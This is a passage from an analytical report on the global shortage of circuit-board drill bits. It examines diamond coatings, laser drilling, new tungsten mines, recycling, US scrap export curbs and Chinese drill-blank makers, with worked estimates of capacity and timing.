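A diamond coating is a layer of real diamond crystals that grows on the bit from a hot gas. Chen, Liu and He (2020), in *Influence of Adhesive Strength, Fatigue Strength and Contact Mechanics*, describe how they coated a 1 mm circuit-board bit:

1. They soaked the bit in an alkaline solution for 30 minutes, which attacked the carbide grains and roughened the surface.
2. They dipped it in acid for one minute to remove cobalt from the surface. Cobalt makes carbon settle as graphite, which prevents the diamond from sticking well.
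3. They shook the bit in a slurry of diamond grit for 20 minutes, using ultrasound.
4. They put it under hot wires in a chamber of hydrogen and acetone vapour. The wires broke up the gases, and diamond grew on the bit at 800 to 900°C for four hours.

The bond between diamond and carbide is the weak point. As the coated bit cools, the carbide shrinks more than the diamond and compresses the film, making it more likely to peel under the added stress of drilling. Zhou and colleagues measured an average compression of 1.55 GPa in a coating with coarse crystals but only 0.11 GPa in one with very fine crystals. Their best coating, a mixed layer of silicon carbide and diamond covered with fine-grained diamond, stuck better than either type of diamond alone, and bits with it also drilled better.

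### Why very thin bits are hard to coat

Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which 15 seconds in the acid bath removed the cobalt, which binds the carbide, from the outer 6.5 µm of a 0.5 mm bit. A 0.125 mm bit has a core only about 50 µm thick, so acid reaching the same depth from both sides would weaken about a quarter of the core.

In their own tests, 0.125 mm bits survived drilling after three minutes in the alkali and 15 seconds in the acid, but broke if they had spent longer in the alkali. Sturdier tools can withstand much longer treatment. *Effect of Substrate Pretreatment Process on the Cutting Performance* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the best results on circuit-board milling cutters after 20 minutes in alkali and 20 seconds in acid, a treatment that helps diamond stick to the cutter but can ruin a thin drill bit.

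The film also blunts the edge. Zhou and colleagues' coatings were about 2.5 µm thick. A film that follows the surface evenly adds its own thickness to the radius of the edge, so a 3.2 µm radius becomes 5.7 µm. In Wang and colleagues' polishing tests, an uncoated 0.4 mm bit was too blunt at 5.6 µm. Blunting affects a 0.1 mm bit more because each edge removes a layer only about 2.5 µm thick. A thinner film would keep the edge sharper but wear through sooner.

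Zhou and colleagues write that diamond is still difficult to deposit on bits thinner than 0.2 mm. They coated 0.125 mm bits, but tested them on a board 0.30 mm thick. The holes were only 2.4 times as deep as they were wide, compared with about 16 times for a 0.25 mm hole in a 4 mm AI board.

### How much longer diamond-coated bits last

The toolmaker Xinrui says diamond-coated bits last 4.5 to 15 times as long as ordinary ones in high-end laminates such as M8 and M9, Cailianshe reports. The bits come from Huilian Electronics, which Xinrui plans to buy, and the 0.25 mm version was shipping in bulk by July 2026. If an ordinary bit lasts 250 holes, a coated one would last 1,125 to 3,750 by Xinrui's figures.

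Others with a commercial interest make similar claims. The carbide seller Meetyou Carbide's *How to Achieve Micro-drill Balanced Design?* puts the gain in drill life at five to seven times for a 3 µm film of fine-grained diamond. A broker's note puts the gain at more than ten times, according to 中财网's *杰美特切入PCB钻针赛道 量价齐升业绩弹性巨大* (2026). The note promotes shares in a phone accessory maker that had bought control of a diamond-coating company.

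Chen and colleagues' university test is more useful because it shows how the bits failed. They drilled a 2 mm circuit board with coated and uncoated 1 mm bits and measured wear on the flank, the surface just behind the cutting edge, every 200 holes. The uncoated bit had 75 µm of wear after 600 holes and about 100 µm after 1,600. The coated bit had less than 10 µm after 1,600 holes, but by then its film had started to peel. On a coated bit made without the diamond slurry, the film came off within 200 holes.

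The coating therefore cut wear to about a tenth, but if a factory retired its bits at 75 µm of wear, the coated bit would last only 2 to 2.7 times as long as the uncoated one. The uncoated bit would last 600 holes, while the coated one was intact after 1,200 and peeling by 1,600. The gain would be larger under a stricter wear limit.

The test also differed from factory drilling. The bit turned at 24,000 rpm and advanced only 100 mm per minute, so it made 480 turns in each hole, compared with about 100 at Union Tool's recommended feed for a 1 mm bit. The extra rubbing probably wore out the uncoated bit faster than normal, which would exaggerate the benefit of diamond. But M9 boards are more abrasive than ordinary ones, so diamond may help more on them.

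A coating can peel suddenly, whereas an uncoated bit wears down gradually. So a factory has to stop using its coated bits before the weakest ones are likely to peel, and it loses some of the extra life the coating gives the others.

Alex Girardot of the drill supplier Perfect Point Precision Carbide Tools was more optimistic, telling LaRont (2024) in *Advancements in Drill Bit Technology* that coatings nearly eliminate breakage and improve accuracy in deep holes. Coatings could do this by reducing friction and so keeping the flutes clear, but acid-etched diamond-coated bits are also more brittle.

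### What coatings can do for the shortage

Bit makers are using more coatings partly to make up for the shortage of high-end blanks, Cailianshe reports. Coated bits made up 35.4% of Dtech's total in 2025, and its Hong Kong prospectus forecasts 51.6% by 2030. The company's half-year results for 2026 put the share at about half. Unless the two documents measure the share differently, Dtech has almost reached the 2030 forecast.

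If these percentages refer to the number of bits and every coated bit lasts 4.5 times as long as an uncoated one, going from 35.4% to 51.6% would let the same number of bits drill about 25% more holes. The real gain is probably smaller, because the 4.5 figure is a claim for diamond coatings and many coated bits have other films. Debon expects demand for bits to grow by 43% a year, so even a 25% gain would offset only about seven months of growth.

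Coating a bit lowers the tool cost per hole only if it extends the bit's life by a larger factor than it raises the price. If a coated bit costs three to five times as much as an ordinary one and lasts 4.5 times as long, its tool cost per hole would be 67% to 111% of the ordinary bit's. If it lasts 15 times as long, that range would fall to 20% to 33%. A factory that can't get enough bits may choose coated ones even when they save no money.

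### Solid diamond tips

Polycrystalline diamond (PCD) avoids the peeling problem. Manufacturers press diamond grains together at high temperature and pressure, usually with cobalt, to form a solid piece, then cut a tip from it and attach it to a carbide body. A worn PCD tip still has diamond underneath, so it can be reground.

The Chinese company Sifangda said in June that it could supply PCD micro drills 0.2 to 3 mm wide, but that they were still in product validation, according to 第一财经's *四方达：已具备直径φ0.2mm-φ3mm的PCD微钻钻头系列供货能力，处于产品验证阶段* (2026). Thinner bits would be difficult because PCD is brittle and the joint has to carry the full cutting torque. The long fluted body behind the tip would still need strong, fine-grained carbide, so a PCD bit saves tungsten mainly by lasting longer. PCD bits would not necessarily make buyers less dependent on China, because China has also restricted exports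 of superhard materials, which include synthetic diamond.

### Topoint's tools for quartz cloth and PTFE

Topoint showed its tools for quartz cloth and PTFE in October 2026 at the TPCA Show, a circuit-board trade fair in Taiwan, Wang reported. Quartz needs a wear-resistant edge, but PTFE is soft and tends to stretch and smear, so it needs a very sharp edge and smooth flutes. A thick diamond film that works well in quartz could be too blunt for PTFE.

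Topoint was working with board makers on coated bits for drilling PTFE, according to TVBS's *高階鑽針供不應求點火 尖點今早盤一度強漲逾7%*. The article also cites a report that Nvidia's Feynman platform will use PTFE boards in 2028. Analysts expect PTFE laminates without cloth to enter mass production in 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *PCB大展族群鐵青 紅的PTFE10檔是誰？* (2026). These boards could be easier on drill bits because they contain no glass or quartz fibres, though hard ceramic filler would cancel some of the benefit. Neither the boards nor the new bits could do much to ease a shortage in 2026.

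### Laser drilling

A laser removes material with pulses of focused light and uses up no tungsten carbide. Board and substrate factories choose among three main types:

| Laser | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Infrared light, about 10 µm in wavelength, heats and vaporises resin and glass | Copper reflects nearly all the light |
| Ultraviolet | Light with a wavelength of about 0.355 µm cuts copper and resin | Glass and quartz let much of the light through |
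| Ultrafast | Pulses lasting trillionths of a second or less cut almost any material | Each pulse removes very little, and the equipment is expensive |

Ultrafast lasers leave cleaner holes because the heat has hardly any time to spread. The distance it travels during a pulse is roughly:

L = 2 × √(D × t)

Here D measures how quickly heat spreads through the material, and t is the pulse length. In copper, D is about 110 mm² per second, so heat travels about 2 µm during a 10-nanosecond pulse, which is common for ultraviolet lasers, but only 0.02 µm during one lasting a trillionth of a second.

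Carbon dioxide lasers suit the shallow vias in the outer layers of a chip substrate. The factory removes any copper covering the spot, and the laser then burns through the insulating film to the copper pad below. The pad reflects the light, so the hole stops there. The laser can also make narrower vias than a drill bit reliably can.

That reflection becomes an obstacle in a deep through-hole, which may have to cross dozens of copper layers. The beam also spreads out on either side of its focus:

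w = w₀ × √(1 + (λ × z ÷ (π × w₀²))²)

Here w₀ is the beam's radius at its focus, w is its radius at a distance z from the focus, and λ is the wavelength. If a carbon dioxide laser with a wavelength of 10.6 µm focuses to a spot 0.1 mm wide in the middle of a 4 mm thick board, the beam is 0.29 mm wide at the board's surface, 2 mm away, which is too wide for a 0.25 mm hole.

Ultraviolet light spreads much less, but laser-drilled holes usually taper, and these holes have to keep their width all the way down. If the wall leaned inwards by 2°, a hole 0.25 mm wide would close before reaching the far side of a 4 mm board. Drilling from both sides would leave a neck only 0.11 mm wide in the middle. The laser would also have to remove far more material, because a straight 0.25 mm hole through 4 mm of board has 250 times the volume of a via 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm deep.

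Designers can avoid some deep holes by building the board up in stages and joining its layers with short laser-drilled vias. But a 40-layer board built from a two-layer core, with one layer added to each side at a time, would need 19 rounds of pressing, drilling and plating. If 99% of boards survived each round, about 83% would survive all 19.

Lasers are therefore more likely to replace mechanical drills for thin substrate cores than for thick server boards. Large AI packages often need thicker cores to limit warping, which are also harder to drill with lasers. Topoint offers both mechanical and laser drilling, according to its April 2026 presentation.

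### Comparing the options

The tungsten savings and costs here come from the worked examples above.

| Option | Tungsten saved per hole | Tool cost per hole | Hole quality | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regrinds | 62% | Lower if a regrind costs less than 80% of a new bit | Falls as the bit loses width | In use, mainly for ordinary bits |
| Steel shank instead of solid carbide | 94% | Lower | About the same if the joint is good | Already standard |
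| Hard carbon coating | Depends on the gain in drill life | Lower if life rises by more than the price | Usually better | In mass production, but in short supply |
| Diamond coating | 78–93%, using the company's claim | 20–111% of the cost with an ordinary bit | Good until the film peels | Shipping in bulk at 0.25 mm |
| Solid diamond tip | Unclear | Unclear | Unproven in AI boards | In validation |
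| Laser | 100% | Low for shallow vias, high for deep holes | Good in shallow vias, tapered in deep holes | In use for shallow vias |

Diamond coating has the most potential for deep holes in AI boards, because it lets each scarce blank drill more of them. But diamond is hardest to apply to bits under 0.2 mm wide, which are the ones that depend most on Japanese blanks. Board factories need six to twelve months to approve a supplier, so one that began trials in July 2026 would not normally be approved before 2027.

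## New supplies of tungsten, drill blanks and drill bits

A new mine in South Korea could eventually produce about twice as much tungsten as all the world's circuit-board bits need, but that won't end the drill bit shortage by itself. Few refineries outside China have spare capacity to process the ore, and Japanese companies still make nearly all the carbide fine enough for the thinnest bits.

### New mines

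South Korea's Sangdong mine closed in 1994 because it could not compete with cheap Chinese tungsten. Its owner, Almonty Industries, started engineering work on a new processing plant in 2020 and construction in 2021. The plant received its operating certificate on 17 September 2026 and then produced its first tonne of saleable concentrate (Ko, 2026, *Almonty set to export refined tungsten from Sangdong mine*). Almonty plans to raise output gradually.

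Almonty's Sangdong mine can't have eased the shortage by November. It earned only C$122,000 of the company's C$41.9 million in third-quarter revenue, according to CFi.CN's *Almonty Sangdong首产钨精矿 商业运营落地加速放量* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from Almonty's Panasqueira mine in Portugal.

The Northern Miner's *Almonty clears final hurdle to start producing tungsten concentrate in South Korea* (2026) puts Sangdong's expected output at about 200,000 mtu, evidently per year. That is about 1,590 tonnes of tungsten, or 1.9% of the 85,000 tonnes mined worldwide in 2025.

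To reach that figure, the plant needs higher-grade ore than it started with. It can process 640,000 tonnes of ore a year in its first phase. Mining Technology reports that the plant began with a stockpile of about 139,700 tonnes containing roughly 0.25% tungsten oxide, enough for 2.6 months. A year's supply of ore of that grade would contain only 160,000 mtu, and the plant would lose some of it in processing.

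Japanese blank makers will not get much of Sangdong's output directly. Buyers have committed to more than 90% of first-phase production, CFi.CN reports. They include the Plansee Group, which recently extended its contract by six years and increased the total quantity by 40%. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the concentrate will be shipped to San Francisco and then taken overland to Plansee's refinery in Pennsylvania.

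The Bakuta mine in Kazakhstan is further along and produced most of the country's 2,400 tonnes of tungsten in 2025. Its owner, Jiaxin International Resources, planned to raise the mine's ore-processing capacity from 3.3 million to 4.95 million tonnes a year in 2027. If the 2025 output came from about nine months of work, a full year at that capacity would produce around 4,800 tonnes of tungsten. Jiaxin has Chinese state-owned shareholders and sells its concentrate to China, so the extra tungsten should help Chinese smelters that are short of affordable ore. Powder made from it would need a Chinese export licence to reach Japan.

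Australia's Dolphin mine, on King Island near Tasmania, reopened in 2023 with a plant designed for about 400,000 tonnes of ore a year. Output rose slowly, and the owner repeatedly had to find more money. The world total for 2025 already includes Dolphin's output for that year, so only production above that level would count as new supply.

| Mine | Extra tungsten per year, compared with 2025 | Share of 2025 world output | Planned timing |
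|---|---|---|---|
| Sangdong, phase 1 | 1,590 tonnes | 1.9% | Gradual increase from late 2026 |
| Sangdong, phase 2, if it doubles output | 1,590 tonnes | 1.9% | 2027 |
| Bakuta, after expansion | About 2,400 tonnes | 2.8% | 2027 |

Together these would add about 5,600 tonnes, less than the 6,700 tonnes by which Project Blue estimates Chinese output fell in 2025.

### Refining outside China

Sangdong's 200,000 mtu would make about 2,260 tonnes of APT, nearly three times China's total APT exports in 2024, but only if a refinery has spare capacity to process it.

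Plansee's plant in Pennsylvania was already working at capacity early in 2026. The group's chairman, Karlheinz Wex, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it could sell 50% to 60% more and was thinking of expanding. An expansion of that size would add 6,000 to 7,200 tonnes of powder a year, more than all the new mine output in the table. Without the expansion, Sangdong's ore would mostly replace other material the plant now uses and add little to the world's powder supply.

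Almonty (2026) also plans to build a tungsten oxide plant, which could matter more to drill makers than the mine because Sumitomo can make fine carbide directly from oxide. But the mine took six years to go from engineering work to its first tonne of concentrate, so the oxide plant is unlikely to help soon.

In 2024 Mitsubishi Materials bought H.C. Starck, a German company that refines and recycles tungsten. The purchase gives Mitsubishi, one of the two main Japanese makers of drill blanks, some refining capacity in Europe, though H.C. Starck has its own customers to supply.

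Only seven companies in the United States can turn concentrate, APT, oxide or scrap into powder and similar products, according to Huxiu's *旧电池和钨废料遭疯抢，美国紧急截留，日韩慌了* (2026), citing the US Geological Survey. Joseph Miller of the mining company Mission Critical Metals says in Argus's *US tungsten scrap export curbs raise concern* (2026) that new capacity could take years. Market participants expect existing companies to expand before newcomers build anything large.

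### Recycling used tools

Worn carbide tools are a much richer source of tungsten than ore. A kilogram of carbide scrap contains about 860 g of the metal, while a kilogram of Sangdong's stockpiled ore contains about 2 g. Recyclers have two main ways to recover tungsten from scrap.

In the zinc process, a recycler heats the scrap with molten zinc to around 900°C. The zinc seeps in and combines with the cobalt, which makes the pieces swell and fall apart. The recycler then boils off the zinc in a vacuum and crushes what is left into a powder of tungsten carbide and cobalt. This uses less energy than making the powder from ore and does not need a refinery.

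But the recycled powder keeps the grain size of the old tool, so scrap from a mining drill with grains several micrometres across does not yield the 0.2 µm powder needed for a thin circuit-board bit. Grades also differ in their additives and cobalt content, so the recycler has to sort the scrap carefully.

The chemical process removes these limits. The recycler oxidises the scrap and then turns it into APT, much as a refinery does with ore. A powder maker can then choose the grain size as if the tungsten had come from a mine. But this takes the same kind of equipment as refining ore, so where refineries are full, scrap and ore compete for capacity.

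Even zinc-process powder could help makers of fine blanks indirectly. If manufacturers of large tools used more of it, they would leave more new APT for everyone else.

Japan's toolmaking industry association has worked with the economy ministry to greatly expand a scheme that collects and recycles used tungsten tools, 박 reports. An official at the association said that companies had never been more aware of the need to save and recycle material. Recycling does not produce a large tonnage quickly, though, because a factory can only return a tool once it has worn out.

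Even if factories returned every worn-out circuit-board bit, recyclers would get less than the 780 tonnes of tungsten used to make the world's bits each year, because toolmakers grind away part of the carbide before they sell the bits. For a 0.2 mm bit with 4 mm flutes, ground from the 10 mm piece assumed earlier, about 39% of the carbide becomes grinding waste. This waste collects in a few large factories, so it is easier to gather than billions of tiny tools. But it contains oil and grit from the grinding wheels, and usually needs the chemical process.

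### The US restrictions on scrap

The United States is trying to keep its tungsten scrap in the country. On 30 July 2026, the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026) declared recoverable critical minerals scarce and essential to national defence. A week later, the Commerce Department published an order requiring American sellers of tungsten scrap to sell all of it to US buyers.

The order took effect on 27 August and lasts until 27 August 2027 unless the department changes it, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS restricts exports of black mass tungsten waste and scrap* (2026). It also covers shredded lithium-ion batteries. Sellers can ask for an exception, for example if they face unusual hardship or a foreign company will refine the scrap and send the tungsten back. The department intends to answer within 14 days, but sellers must obey the order while they wait. So in practice exporters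 need permission, as they do for tungsten powder in China.

The order is likely to hurt Japan. US exports of tungsten scrap reached 2,183 tonnes in the first half of 2026, almost as much as the 2,202 tonnes exported in all of 2025, Argus reports. Japan, Germany and South Korea were the biggest buyers. The jump came just as Japan stopped receiving Chinese APT, which suggests that Japanese companies were using American scrap as a substitute.

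At the pace of the first half, the US would export roughly 4,370 tonnes of scrap a year. If the scrap was 86% tungsten, it contained about 3,750 tonnes of the metal, more than twice the planned output of Sangdong's first phase. Japan's APT imports from China in 2024 contained about 480 tonnes. If Japan was buying an eighth of America's exported scrap, it would lose as much tungsten without that scrap as it did when Chinese APT shipments stopped. Japan was probably buying more than an eighth, since it was one of the three largest buyers.

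The order may not help American toolmakers much at first, and one trader called it "a death sentence for exporters". On 31 July, used carbide inserts and rounds sold for $28 to $34 per pound, the lowest price of the year. That is about $72 to $87 per kilogram of tungsten, roughly a fifth of what the metal cost in European APT. Processors were running near capacity and had enough scrap for the next few months, according to Argus. Keeping more scrap in the country would mostly make it cheaper.

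Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports instead that foreign buyers sometimes offered several times as much as American ones. The two accounts are compatible, because American processors that could not handle more scrap had little reason to bid high, while a Japanese company with spare recycling capacity and no Chinese APT had a strong reason to.

Sellers expect the department to grant exceptions mainly for scrap that comes back to the United States after refining. Such exceptions would give Japanese recycling plants work but leave no tungsten for Japanese drill blanks. A wider exception for allied countries would do more for AI hardware, because American server makers depend on boards drilled in Asia. The US government could therefore worsen a shortage that affects American technology companies.

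### Stockpiles and joint projects

Japan has kept a state stockpile of tungsten and several other metals since 1983 for interruptions like this one. Circuit-board drill bits use only about 65 tonnes of tungsten a month worldwide, so a small release could keep the blank makers supplied if the government sent it to them and a refinery could turn it into fine powder. A general release would mostly go to makers of larger tools.

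The United States is considering adding to its reserves. In July, the Defense Logistics Agency asked for information about buying up to 200 tonnes of tungsten scrap, but did not commit to buying any. The United States has also banned Chinese tungsten from defence uses, Wex told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Arms makers therefore need tungsten from the few mines and refineries outside China, and Japanese toolmakers are looking for supplies from the same sources. Defence uses about 10% of the world's tungsten, more than five times what Sangdong's first phase will produce.

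Joint projects between the United States and Japan are further along for other minerals. Pao (2026), in *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports*, describes a gallium plant in Australia that has $174 million from the US Department of Defense and support from the Japanese trading house Sojitz. The plant should produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year, but this won't ease the shortage of drill bits. In August, the US Department of Energy announced $500 million for seven projects in mineral processing, battery manufacturing and recycling. Pao also reports that slow negotiations between governments could hold back the joint effort.

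A similar arrangement for tungsten could be useful if it paid for refining. The United States has more scrap than it can process, and Japanese blank makers cannot get enough powder. A contract that let Japanese companies keep part of the tungsten they refined from American scrap would help both countries, but the current exceptions do not clearly allow it.

The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act, passed in 2024, classifies tungsten as a strategic material. By 2030 the EU wants to process at least 40% of the strategic materials it uses and to get no more than 65% of any of them from a single outside country. Selected mines should get their permits within 27 months, and selected processing plants within 15 months. A refinery that applied at the end of 2026 could therefore wait until early 2028 for permission to build. Germany is also losing American scrap, for the same reason as Japan.

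### New drill blanks

Three Chinese makers of drill blanks told Cailianshe in the summer of 2026 that they were ready to replace some Japanese blanks. All three can buy tungsten at Chinese prices.

| Company | Capacity | Sizes and types |
|---|---|---|
| Xinrui | 20 million blanks a month, planned from the third quarter of 2026 | In bulk for 0.25 mm bits; customers testing the 0.2 mm version |
| Zhuzhou Cemented Carbide | Output rising, no figure given | Developing blanks for bits with aspect ratios above 35 |
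| Xiamen Tungsten | Sufficient, according to the company | Blanks for circuit-board bits and milling cutters, no smallest size given |

If each of Xinrui's blanks makes one bit, 20 million blanks a month would make 240 million bits a year. That is about 7% of the bits that Debon Securities estimates the world needed in 2025, and only 16% of the increase it forecasts for 2026. The blanks would need only about 53 tonnes of tungsten a year, so raw material should not limit production.

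Xinrui says its 0.25 mm blanks perform as well as imported ones. It makes some for its own use and plans to sell others, so not all of this capacity will reach independent bit makers.

Zhuzhou's work is more relevant to thick AI boards. At an aspect ratio of 35, a 0.2 mm bit has flutes 7 mm long, enough to drill well beyond 4 mm. The company is improving its ultra-fine powder, converting equipment to make blanks for AI boards and working with universities on the longest types. Its parent company, China Tungsten and Hightech, also owns the bit maker Jinzhou. Zhuzhou and Jinzhou can test new blanks without negotiating terms for each batch, which may help Zhuzhou improve faster than a blank maker that has to find a customer willing to test its blanks.

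Xiamen Tungsten said it has no problem with performance or capacity, but the claim is hard to assess because the company did not give a diameter. None of the three companies told Cailianshe that it was selling blanks in bulk for bits thinner than 0.2 mm.

Jia Pang of Frost & Sullivan expects the Japanese cuts to speed up the switch to Chinese blanks, starting with simpler types and gradually moving to harder ones. That seems right. Bit makers had little reason to spend months testing a new blank when Sumitomo's worked well, but they can no longer count on getting Sumitomo's. Chinese suppliers also learn from each test what they need to fix.

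If Japanese companies had more powder, they could probably increase supply of the finest blanks sooner than Chinese companies could produce comparable ones, because they already have the process and their customers' approval. But neither Sumitomo nor Mitsubishi has much reason to build a new line while it lacks material for its existing ones.

### New drill bits

Bit makers can expand faster than mines or refineries because they can add grinding machines a few at a time. Dtech and Union Tool also design their own machines, so they depend less on outside equipment suppliers.

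Debon's model implies that the industry has to add capacity for about 1.3 billion bits a year in 2026 alone, or 110 million a month. Topoint's extra 4 million bits a month cover less than 4% of that. Wang reported in October that the company had since outlined plans for more capacity in Taiwan and China. That capacity should help in 2027.

Dtech has to provide much more of the growth. In July 2025 it could make over 100 million bits a month. Raising that by half would add 50 million a month, less than half of what Debon's model requires in one year. Its Hong Kong share sale gives it plenty of money for machines. Its main difficulty is getting enough fine blanks, along with coating capacity and customers' approval for its newest types of bit.

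Union Tool has long experience with thin bits, but as a Japanese company it is close to the part of the supply chain that lost the most Chinese tungsten. New grinding machines would increase its output of the thinnest bits only if Sumitomo, Mitsubishi or another supplier could deliver more blanks.

Bit makers also risk adding too much capacity. If board factories stop hoarding, orders for ordinary bits could drop just as the new machines start running. Bit makers might then convert some of those machines to make thinner bits, but that would require finer blanks and more careful inspection.

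### Which shortages could ease first

These estimates are based on the situation in early December 2026. They assume that AI demand keeps growing and China does not relax its restrictions on Japan.

| What is scarce | When it could ease | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bits, 0.3 mm and wider | First half of 2027 | Dtech and others keep expanding; factories stop hoarding |
| Blanks for 0.2 mm bits | Second half of 2027 | Xinrui's version passes customers' tests |
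| Tungsten refining outside China | 2028 or later | Existing refineries expand |
| Blanks for bits thinner than 0.2 mm | 2028 or later | Chinese makers match Japanese quality, or Japanese makers get more powder |

Debon's forecast of a shortage in 2028 is less optimistic, but it assumes very fast growth in demand. Dtech's rising inventory and the supply of cheap Chinese carbide suggest that ordinary bits will become available sooner, even if bits for AI boards do not.

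The shortage of blanks for bits thinner than 0.2 mm will probably be the last constraint on drill making to ease. The Sangdong mine can't do much to relieve it by 2028 unless its tungsten reaches a refinery that supplies Japanese blank makers. The American scrap order will expire in August 2027 unless the US government extends it, and its expiry could help Japan.

A change in Chinese policy could shorten the wait considerably. If China began accepting and approving applications for civilian Japanese buyers in January 2027, the first shipments could follow in March or April under its normal deadline. Bit makers could then receive more of the finest blanks by summer.
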